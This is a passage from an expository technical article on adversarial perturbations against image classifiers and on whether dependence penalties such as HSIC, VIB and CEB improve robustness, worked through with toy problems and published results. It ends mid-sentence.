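# Penalising dependence between inputs and representations as a defence against adversarial perturbations

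## What are adversarial perturbations, representations and dependence?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images, where the change can be too slight for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every pixel of handwritten digits by a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read the altered digits, but a simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong.

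One family of proposed defences adds to the training loss a term that grows with the statistical dependence between a network's input and the outputs of its intermediate layers. The idea is that a layer carrying less information about the input should also carry less of any perturbation an attacker adds to that input. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "information", "dependence" and "robust" mean, so the definitions come first.

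A toy problem illustrates most of these ideas. The input $X$ is −3, −1, 1 or 3, each with probability 1/4. The label $Y$ is the sign of the input, "minus" or "plus".

### Perturbations and attacks

A classifier $h$ split at an intermediate layer has the form $h(x) = g(f(x))$, where $f$ is everything up to and including that layer and $g$ is everything after it. The layer's output, $Z = f(X)$, is the representation. An attacker who knows the whole network may add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, provided that no coordinate of $\delta$ exceeds the perturbation radius $r$ in absolute value. The attacker's knowledge and the radius together make up the threat model. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021), which proposed one of the main dependence penalties, set $r = 0.3$ for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and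 $r = 8/255$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small colour photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight brightness steps out of 255.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss $\mathcal{L}$. Robustness concerns the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause inside the radius, $\mathcal{L}_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \ell(h(X+\delta),Y)\Big]$$

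A classifier's accuracy can be much lower under attack than on unperturbed inputs. In the toy problem, a classifier that outputs "plus" whenever $x > 0.9$ makes no mistakes on the four inputs. But with radius $r = 0.2$, an attacker can move the input 1 down to 0.8 and change the output. The classifier's robust accuracy, meaning the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore 75%. Moving the threshold to 0 gives 100% robust accuracy for every radius below 1 and leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

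The gap is much worse for images because they have so many coordinates. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model. If the weight vector has $n$ entries of average size $m$, an attacker who shifts each pixel by $r$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $rmn$. This change grows with $n$, which runs into the thousands, even though the radius $r$ stays fixed. Random noise changes the output much less because its effects on the sum tend to cancel. In Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiments, a network trained on images with random pixel noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, against 89.4% for one trained without the noise.

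For a deep network, the maximum inside $\mathcal{L}_r$ is usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers run attacks that search for it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, moving every coordinate by $r$ in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than strong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the input back inside the radius if it has left. Attackers often restart PGD from several random points and keep the most damaging result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a gradient-based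 attacker gains little from more restarts on networks like theirs.

An attacker can also change the quantity that PGD tries to increase. One option is the CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, $\max_{i \ne y} s_i - s_y$. It is positive when the classifier is wrong. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, it lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. They propose it as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest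 possible attack.

A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack comes with it. Every such figure is an upper bound, because an attack that finds nothing does not prove that nothing is there. Wang and colleagues report results for an MNIST network, trained on PGD examples without any dependence penalty, that show how much the choice can matter:

| Attack at $r = 0.3$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
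| None | 98.40% |
| FGSM | 93.44% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 94.56% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 89.63% |
| AutoAttack | 86.62% |

The 20-step attack does worse than the one-step attack because its steps are too small to reach the perturbation limit. Wang and colleagues used steps of 0.01, so 20 steps from the clean image can change a pixel by at most 0.2, while the threat model allows 0.3.

### Adversarial training and gradient obfuscation

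The standard defence is adversarial training, which minimises $\mathcal{L}_r$ directly. At each update the trainer attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach more than 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Two later variants change the loss. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, and MART puts more weight on inputs that the network already gets wrong. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial training usually takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. A penalty that needs only clean data is appealing in large part because it avoids this extra time.

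Defences that need little computation have a poor record, usually because of gradient obfuscation. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes that gradient vanish, point the wrong way or fluctuate at random, the attack fails even though damaging perturbations still exist close to the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

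A model can block gradient-based attacks by accident. Croce and Hein studied a published CIFAR-10 model whose raw class scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss was zero at almost every pixel, and PGD failed. Dividing all the scores by a constant let the attack work, although this changes none of the model's decisions. Any penalty that alters the scale of a network's outputs could produce or remove this effect without changing the network's real robustness.

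Randomness can also obfuscate gradients, which matters here because some dependence penalties require noise inside the network. An attacker who computes the gradient from one random draw gets a poor estimate. Athalye and colleagues average over many draws to get a usable one. They also list warning signs of obfuscation, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and gradient-free attacks that beat gradient-based ones. These signs are useful, but their absence does not rule out obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that defences that inject noise often get most of their apparent robustness from obfuscation, and that the usual five signs do not catch every case.

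### Mutual information

Mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is the average reduction in uncertainty about $X$ that comes from knowing $Z$. For discrete variables,

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

in bits. It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are independent. In the toy problem, a representation that copies the input has four possible values, each of which identifies $X$, and the formula gives 2 bits. A representation that records only the sign gives 1 bit, since two candidates for $X$ always remain. Both contain the full 1 bit about the label.

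The definition causes trouble in ordinary networks, where a layer is a deterministic function of the input. Suppose the layer is one neuron, $Z = \tanh(wX)$. For any nonzero $w$, the four inputs produce four different outputs, so $I(X;Z)$ is 2 bits, even at $w = 0.000001$, where the outputs are nearly identical. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general result for strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. If the inputs are discrete, $I(X;Z)$ equals the entropy of the input for all but a negligible set of weights, and if they are continuous, it is infinite. Training can't change it in either case. A deterministic layer loses information only if it sends different inputs to exactly the same value, as a hard threshold does.

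Earlier studies had nonetheless reported that mutual information falls during training. Goldfeld and colleagues attribute those falls to rounding layer outputs into bins before computing the estimate. On a dataset of 4,096 inputs, the estimates settled at about 8.3 nats, the entropy of the dataset, once the bins were small enough. The falls reflected inputs of the same class moving closer together in the layer, but the true mutual information stayed constant.

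If noise is added, so that $Z = \tanh(wX) + \text{noise}$, outputs much closer together than the noise level become hard to tell apart, and $I(X;Z)$ falls towards zero as $w$ shrinks. Goldfeld and colleagues describe $I(X;Z)$ as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable through the noise. A little noise barely reduces accuracy. Their MNIST networks averaged 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

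### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures dependence through similarity. Take two inputs at random, together with their representations. HSIC is large if similar inputs tend to have similar representations, beyond what chance would produce. A kernel is the function that scores how similar two items are, and HSIC needs one kernel for inputs, $k_X$, and one for representations, $k_Z$. With $(X',Z')$ an independent copy of $(X,Z)$, the population formula is

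$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) ={}& \mathbb{E}\big[k_X(X,X')\,k_Z(Z,Z')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k_X(X,X')\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[k_Z(Z,Z')\big] \\ &- 2\,\mathbb{E}_{X,Z}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[k_X(X,X')\big]\,\mathbb{E}_{Z'}\big[k_Z(Z,Z')\big]\Big]\end{aligned}$$

*Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2020) gives another way to understand HSIC. Two variables $X$ and $Z$ can be uncorrelated and still dependent, but they must be independent if $s(X)$ and $t(Z)$ are uncorrelated for every pair of bounded continuous functions $s$ and $t$. Each kernel defines a large class of such functions, and HSIC sums the squared covariances over all pairs of basis functions, one from each class.

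Independent variables always have an HSIC of zero. A zero HSIC implies independence only if the kernels are rich enough, or "characteristic". Gaussian and Laplace kernels are, whereas the linear kernel, which just multiplies two numbers, detects only linear relationships, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) explains. In the toy problem, for example, let $Z$ be the absolute value of $X$, so that −3 and 3 both become 3. This $Z$ contains 1 bit of information about the input, but its covariance with $X$ is zero, and so is HSIC with linear kernels.

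The simplest characteristic kernel for a finite set scores 1 if two items are equal and 0 otherwise. With that kernel on every variable, the formulas give these values:

| Representation $Z$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(Y;Z)$ | $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ | $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| Sign only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Size only | 1 bit | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
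| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures rank the representations the same way for dependence on the input, but they differ on dependence on the label. The copy and the sign contain equal information about $Y$, yet HSIC with the label doubles when inputs that share a label also share a representation. A training method that raises $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z)$ therefore pushes towards merging inputs that share a label, even without a penalty on $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$. This makes it harder to tell which term caused a gain in robustness.

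HSIC also behaves differently from mutual information in a deterministic layer such as $\tanh(wX)$. As $w$ shrinks, the layer's four outputs become more similar under a Gaussian kernel, and HSIC falls smoothly to zero while mutual information stays at 2 bits. HSIC can therefore be used without added noise. However, it depends on scale, so multiplying a layer's outputs by a constant changes its HSIC, even though the next layer could undo the multiplication.

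### From the information bottleneck to a training penalty

The idea of limiting one kind of dependence while preserving another comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They looked for a compressed version of a signal that still predicts a second variable of interest. In the present notation, they minimise

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth. In the toy problem the copy of the input scores $2 - \beta$, the sign $1 - \beta$, the size 1 and the constant 0. The sign is the best choice for any $\beta$ above 1. Below that, a bit about the label is not worth its cost and the constant wins, which is a useful reminder that an objective of this kind can destroy a classifier if the weights are wrong.

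Methods that use the principle for robustness mostly fit one template:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_x\, D(X,Z) - \lambda_y\, D(Y,Z)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of dependence, and the trainer chooses the positive weights $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$. The term in $D(X,Z)$ is the dependence penalty, and the term in $D(Y,Z)$ is the label term. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) use trainable bounds on mutual information. *The HSIC Bottleneck* (Ma, Lewis and Kleijn, 2019) replaces the usual loss with the two terms, using HSIC for both. Wang and colleagues restore the usual loss and sum the HSIC terms over all layers, a method they call HBaR (HSIC Bottleneck as Regularizer). Replacing $\mathcal{L}$ with $\mathcal{L}_r$ combines the penalty with adversarial training.

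### Three claims that need different evidence

Wang and colleagues write that minimising $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ "naturally reduces the influence of an adversarial attack". This statement relies on three claims, and readers can easily mistake support for one as support for the others.

One claim is that the penalty lowers the dependence between the input $X$ and the representation $Z$. This can be tested by training the same network with and without the penalty and comparing the dependence in each case. The penalty may not lower it, since the loss has other terms that affect the same layers.

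Another claim is that lower dependence implies lower sensitivity, where sensitivity means how far $h(x+\delta)$ can move from $h(x)$ within the radius. It is mathematical and needs a proof. In the toy problem, let the representation $Z$ be the classifier's answer. The classifiers with thresholds at 0 and 0.9 then have identical representations on the four inputs, so every measure of dependence has the same value for both. Yet at $r = 0.2$ one has 100% robust accuracy and the other 75%. A theorem connecting dependence to sensitivity therefore needs a further assumption about the inputs or the network.

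The last claim is that the trained model resists strong attacks. Only experiments can establish this, using at least AutoAttack and preferably attacks designed for this defence. The claim could be true even if the proposed theorems were wrong, because the penalty might help in some other way. A correct theorem would not guarantee it, since the bound could be too loose to matter at a radius of 8/255.

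## Why might discarding input information make a classifier harder to fool?

The case for a dependence penalty began as an intuition, and the theorems came later. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, introduced VIB, which maps each image to a cloud of possible representations instead of a single point. They suggested that small, idiosyncratic perturbations would have trouble getting through. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, wanted to make models "less sensitive to the inputs in the first place" by limiting the complexity of the representation. Wang and colleagues base their claim for the HSIC penalty on the idea that it removes redundant or noisy information. None of them sets out the steps formally, but they all rely on something like this:

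1. An input contains a lot of information that is irrelevant to its label.
2. Adversarial perturbations work by changing that irrelevant information.
3. A representation trained with a dependence penalty drops it.
4. A perturbation therefore moves the representation, and so the output, less.

Premise 1 is easy to accept. Naming one of ten digits takes at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels, many of which reflect slant, thickness and position. But "irrelevant" can mean either that people would ignore the information or that it doesn't help to predict the label once the rest is known. The penalties use only the second, statistical meaning, while much of the argument's appeal comes from the first.

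### Two features, one easy to flip

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, devised a problem in which the argument ought to succeed. The label $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The wide feature, $x_1$, lies anywhere between 0 and 10 when the label is 1 and anywhere between −10 and 0 when it is −1, so its sign always gives the label. The narrow feature, $x_2$, lies between −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. The wide sign therefore contains 1 bit about the label, and the narrow sign contains

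$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits.}$$

The information bottleneck minimises $I(X;Z) - \beta I(Y;Z)$. Keeping only the wide sign scores $1-\beta$, keeping only the narrow sign scores $1-0.53\beta$, and keeping both scores $1.47-\beta$. For any $\beta$ above 1, keeping only the wide sign gives the lowest of these scores, and no other representation can score lower. A representation computed from the input can't contain more information about the label than about the input, so its score is at least $(1-\beta)\,I(Y;Z)$. This is at least $1-\beta$, because $I(Y;Z)$ is at most 1 bit.

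Relying on $x_1$ rather than $x_2$ is also more robust, because at radius $r = 1$ an attacker can flip the sign of $x_1$ for only a tenth of inputs but can flip the sign of $x_2$ for all of them.

The classifier that Korshunova and colleagues trained with VIB did not rely on $x_1$ alone. It was vulnerable to an attack that shifts $x_2$ by 1 in the direction opposite to the label. They suggest several possible causes, including the training algorithm, the approximations in VIB and the competition between its two terms, without settling on one. Another possibility is that a network whose output varies smoothly with $x_1$ gives uncertain predictions when $x_1$ is near zero, so $x_2$ provides useful extra evidence there. $x_2$ would be fully redundant only if the output changed in a sharp step at $x_1 = 0$.

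Premise 3 is therefore doubtful even in a problem with two features, and results on MNIST give another reason for caution. Alemi and colleagues found that their most accurate VIB models had between 10 and 100 bits of information about the image, well above the 3.3 bits needed for the label. These figures are upper bounds, so the true amounts may be smaller, but they leave plenty of room for information that the label does not require.

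### Swapping the reliabilities

Now leave the inputs exactly as they are and let the label be the sign of $x_2$ instead. The narrow feature becomes the perfect predictor, and the wide one is right 90% of the time. The distribution of inputs hasn't changed, so neither has $I(X;Z)$ for any given representation. Only the label term is different, and it now favours the fragile feature. A classifier that outputs the sign of one feature has these accuracies:

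| Label | Feature kept | $I(Y;Z)$ | No attack | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_1$ | Wide | 1 bit | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Sign of $x_1$ | Narrow | 0.53 bits | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| Sign of $x_2$ | Wide | 0.53 bits | 90% | 85.5% | 81% |
| Sign of $x_2$ | Narrow | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 0% |

In the swapped problem, the ideal bottleneck keeps the narrow sign and has 0% robust accuracy at $r = 1$. Keeping the wide sign would have given 81%. The bottleneck ranks features by how much they reveal about the label, regardless of how far an attacker must move them. In the original problem, the most relevant feature also happened to be the most robust.

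HSIC takes distances between inputs into account, but it still penalises the robust feature more than the fragile one. With a Gaussian kernel of width 5 on the inputs and a match-or-no-match kernel on the signs, $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ is about 0.13 for the wide sign and 0.09 for the narrow sign, whichever is the label. The wide sign has the higher value because differences in $x_1$ account for most of the distance between inputs, so nearby inputs usually share its sign. $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z)$ is 0.25 for the sign that defines the label and 0.16 for the other. In the swapped problem, both terms therefore favour the fragile feature, whatever their weights.

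A less obvious version of this reversal appears in a second toy problem, which Korshunova and colleagues borrowed from earlier work. One feature is −1 or 1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features are mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but each averages 0.3 in the direction of the label. An attacker with radius 0.6 can reverse all 100 averages without changing the sign of the first feature. The mean of the 100 weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. Together, the weak features predict the label better than the first feature does, so a bottleneck that puts enough weight on the label is likely to keep them. Korshunova and colleagues had expected compression to make VIB concentrate on the first feature. The trained VIB classifier looked more robust than a linear one, but only when it averaged its predictions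 over random draws of its internal noise.

The swapped problem undermines premise 4 too. The narrow sign has 1 bit of information about the input, the minimum for a perfectly accurate classifier, yet an attacker can flip it by moving $x_2$ a short distance across zero.

Alemi and colleagues map each input to a cloud of representations, which offers a partial answer. If a perturbation moves the centre of the cloud by much less than the cloud's width, later layers can hardly detect the change. However, a network can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the representation, and the penalty limits this only on average over the data. The explanation also doesn't apply to Fischer and Alemi's tests of their CEB models, which have noise during training but not at test time. Any robustness in those models must come from what the network learned.

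### Do attacks use irrelevant information?

The swapped problem would matter less if fragile features in real images were poor predictors. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give evidence that they are often good ones. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of −1 and 1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if a positive correlation survives the worst perturbation within the radius:

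$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\phi(X)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} Y\phi(X+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. In the swapped problem, the sign of $x_2$ scores 1 on the first test and −1 on the second at $r = 1$.

To find out whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, picked a target class and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network choose that class. They then relabelled the image with the target. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, because an image that plainly shows a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained new networks on this data and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images:

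| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The last row is the stricter test. With random target classes, a small amount of information from robust features can leak into the labels, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In the last row, the original class determines the target, so the visible content of the training images is consistently paired with the wrong class, and a network that relied on it would do badly on ordinary images. The networks still scored well above chance, so they must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also predict the labels of unaltered photographs.

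Premise 2 is therefore false for many attacks. They change information that is statistically relevant to the label, even though people don't notice it. A label term rewards the network for keeping this information. So does the ordinary training loss, which, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, draws on the same work to argue for compression. He proposes that a good representation satisfies $I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z)$, so that it has all the information needed for the label and nothing more. Such a representation would scale each feature by its importance for predicting $Y$, so an attacker would have to change an unimportant feature a lot to affect the output. Fischer presents the link to adversarial robustness as a hypothesis to test by experiment, without proof. The hypothesis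 is plausible for fragile features that predict the label weakly. Compression does not protect against fragile features that predict it strongly, and some do, since fragile features can give 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without help from the visible content.

A penalty could still remove a strong but fragile feature if a robust one made it redundant, as in the original toy problem. It is unclear how often this happens in images. Fischer and Alemi note that a CIFAR-10 network reaches 95.5% accuracy with ordinary training but 87.3% with adversarial training. The robust features that networks currently learn do not seem to fully replace the fragile ones, although the gap could also arise because adversarial training is difficult.

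Some attacks fit premise 2 better. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that another researcher constructed without using predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. A penalty could in principle reduce these without lowering accuracy. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) points out that some fragile features respond to small patterns entangled with those that robust features use, so a network may be unable to discard the fragile features and keep the robust ones.

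Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives the best support for the idea that discarding information can help. They altered the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained useful. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy. When they repeated the procedure with features from an ordinary network, the new classifier had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Removing the right information can therefore make a classifier more robust, but in this experiment the selection came from an adversarially trained network.

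### Can a network discard too much?

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that ordinary networks already ignore too much relevant information in their inputs. They built a network that can be run in reverse to recover an input exactly from its full set of outputs. A few of these outputs are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. When they combined the class scores from one image with the ignored outputs from another and ran the network in reverse, the resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked for almost any image in MNIST and ImageNet. The network classified about as well as a standard ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A similar attack succeeded on a conventional ResNet-152.

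Undefended networks discard a great deal of information and are still easy to fool with tiny perturbations, which counts against the view that discarding information brings robustness. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work finding that, for robust networks, it is hard to find images with different content but nearly equal class scores. Robustness appears to depend more on which information a network discards than on how much.

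Wang and colleagues say that minimising $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ alone would destroy useful information, so they also reward $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z)$. This label term is a reasonable guard against losing the label altogether, though even that depends on how the terms are weighted. Fischer and Alemi's most heavily compressed CIFAR-10 models fell to chance accuracy, although their loss rewarded correct labels.

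The label term does less to preserve several sources of the same information. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this by adding a single pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. A standard ResNet made no errors on the training set, but its error rate was 73.8% on test images without the extra pixel. The pixel alone supplies all 3.3 bits about the label, so the label term is already at its maximum and does not favour keeping the digit's shape as well. A representation that keeps the pixel and drops the shape is therefore ideal by the bottleneck's standard. When background textures revealed the digit in training but appeared at random in testing, the error rate was 87.8%.

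As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored outputs, while training the main network to make that prediction fail. In the reversible network, this lowered the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. This remedy works against a dependence penalty, because it pushes the network to retain every source of label information, while the penalty discourages retaining redundant sources.

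Tramèr and colleagues found a related problem in the final decisions of robust classifiers. They changed MNIST digits within a fixed radius so that people would read a different digit, then asked 40 people to label the results. At $r = 0.4$, an automated method changed the human label for 37% of 100 images, and editing by hand changed it for 88% of 50 images. They then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy at that radius. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automated examples but matched the human labels for only 63% of them, and for 12% of the hand-made examples. The guarantee was correct, but it assumed that no change within the radius could alter the true label.

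The problem also arises at $r = 0.3$, the radius Wang and colleagues use for MNIST, where the automated method changed the human label for 21% of images. On images whose human label had changed, an undefended network matched the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. The samples are small, but they suggest that high robust accuracy on MNIST can partly reflect insensitivity to meaningful changes. The concern is weaker for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the meaningful perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues cite for that dataset are three to four times larger.

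They attribute the problem to "overly-robust" features, which predict the label in a particular dataset and resist large perturbations but have little to do with what people see. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A label term rewards this clue because it predicts the label, just as it rewards a fragile clue that does so. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images made the classifiers' labels match people's more often, because it trained the classifiers to ignore those changes. However, classifiers trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

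Neither the dependence penalty nor the label term includes the radius or any description of the attacker, so training needs another source of information about which changes matter. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, use an adversarially trained teacher network as that source. They replace the usual compression term with one that matches a network's internal features to the teacher's. They also train on adversarial examples, so their models' robustness is not evidence that compression alone would provide it.

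## How is dependence measured and penalised during training?

Gradient descent can lower a penalty only if the penalty changes smoothly with the network's weights. In an ordinary network, mutual information does not, as the tanh example showed: it is either infinite or fixed until a layer merges inputs. Suppose a layer applies the common ReLU activation to the four inputs of the toy problem, so that $Z = \max(0, X - b)$ for some threshold $b$:

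| Threshold $b$ | Inputs the layer merges | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | None | 2 bits |
| From −1 to just below 1 | −3 and −1 | 1.5 bits |
| From 1 to just below 3 | −3, −1 and 1 | 0.81 bits |
| 3 or more | All four | 0 |

Within each row the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so the optimiser has no direction to follow. Ma and colleagues give this as one reason not to train on mutual information directly.

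Rounding the outputs into bins gives an estimate that changes more often, but the estimate depends on the choice of bins, as Goldfeld and colleagues found. If $Z = 0.2X$, the four outputs are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Bins of width 1 with an edge at zero preserve only the sign and give 1 bit, while bins of width 0.5 give 2 bits, which is the true value. Ma and colleagues cite Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger, among others, for the argument that published results on the information bottleneck in deep networks may be due more to the approximations and architectures than to mutual information itself.

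Some training methods, such as VIB and CEB, add noise, which makes the mutual information between input and representation finite and smooth. Others replace mutual information with another measure of dependence.

### VIB: noise and a standard Gaussian

VIB's cloud of representations for each image is Gaussian. The encoder outputs its means $\mu(x)$ and standard deviations $\sigma(x)$, and the representation is a random draw:

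$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

All the randomness comes from $\epsilon$, which doesn't depend on the weights, so backpropagation works as usual. For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a 256-dimensional representation. A single linear layer then turned $z$ into class probabilities, $q(y|z)$.

Computing $I(X;Z)$ exactly would require $p(z)$, the average of the clouds over every possible image, which is out of reach. VIB uses a fixed standard Gaussian, $r(z)$, in its place. The substitution can only raise the result:

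$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|X)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \ge I(X;Z)$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative. For Gaussian clouds with independent coordinates it has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\big)$$

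A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3 nats to the penalty. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, but if it has those values for every image, it also contains no information about the image.

VIB needs no separate label term. Because $I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\ln q(Y|Z)]$, and the entropy of the labels, $H(Y)$, is constant, lowering the usual cross-entropy loss raises a lower bound on $I(Y;Z)$. The full loss is

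$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(Y|Z)\big] + \lambda_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|X)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big]$$

Alemi and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\lambda_x$. A larger $\beta$ therefore means more compression in their paper and less in Tishby and colleagues' notation.

Each training step needs only one noise draw per image. At test time, Alemi and colleagues either averaged the class probabilities over 12 draws or used the mean of the representation's distribution, and saw no noticeable difference. But Korshunova and colleagues, who also used 12 draws in training, found that the two procedures gave different robust accuracies.

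The penalty weight, $\lambda_x$, determines how much noise the network retains. When it is close to zero, the encoder learns very small standard deviations and becomes nearly deterministic. On MNIST, the error rate rose sharply once $\lambda_x$ passed about 0.01, where the information in the representation fell below the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. On ImageNet, a weight of 0.01 reduced the estimated information from over 10,000 bits to about 45, while accuracy rose slightly, from 78.87% to 80.12%. But the ImageNet encoder started from 1,536 features computed by a frozen, pretrained network, so the penalty could not change how that network responds to a perturbation.

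### CEB: a separate Gaussian for each class

VIB penalises all information about the input, including the information that identifies the label, while the cross-entropy loss rewards the latter. CEB penalises only the excess. Fischer starts from an identity that holds because the representation depends on the label only through the input:

$$I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) - I(Y;Z)$$

The left side is the information that $Z$ gives about the input once the label is known. Its ideal value is zero on any dataset, whereas the ideal value of VIB's compression term depends on how much information the inputs contain about the labels.

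To bound $I(X;Z|Y)$, CEB replaces VIB's single standard Gaussian with one Gaussian per class, centred on a learned mean $\mu_y$. Fischer and Alemi give these Gaussians and the encoder's clouds a variance of 1 in every coordinate. The KL divergence then reduces to half the squared distance between the encoder's output $f(x)$ and the mean of its class, and the loss becomes

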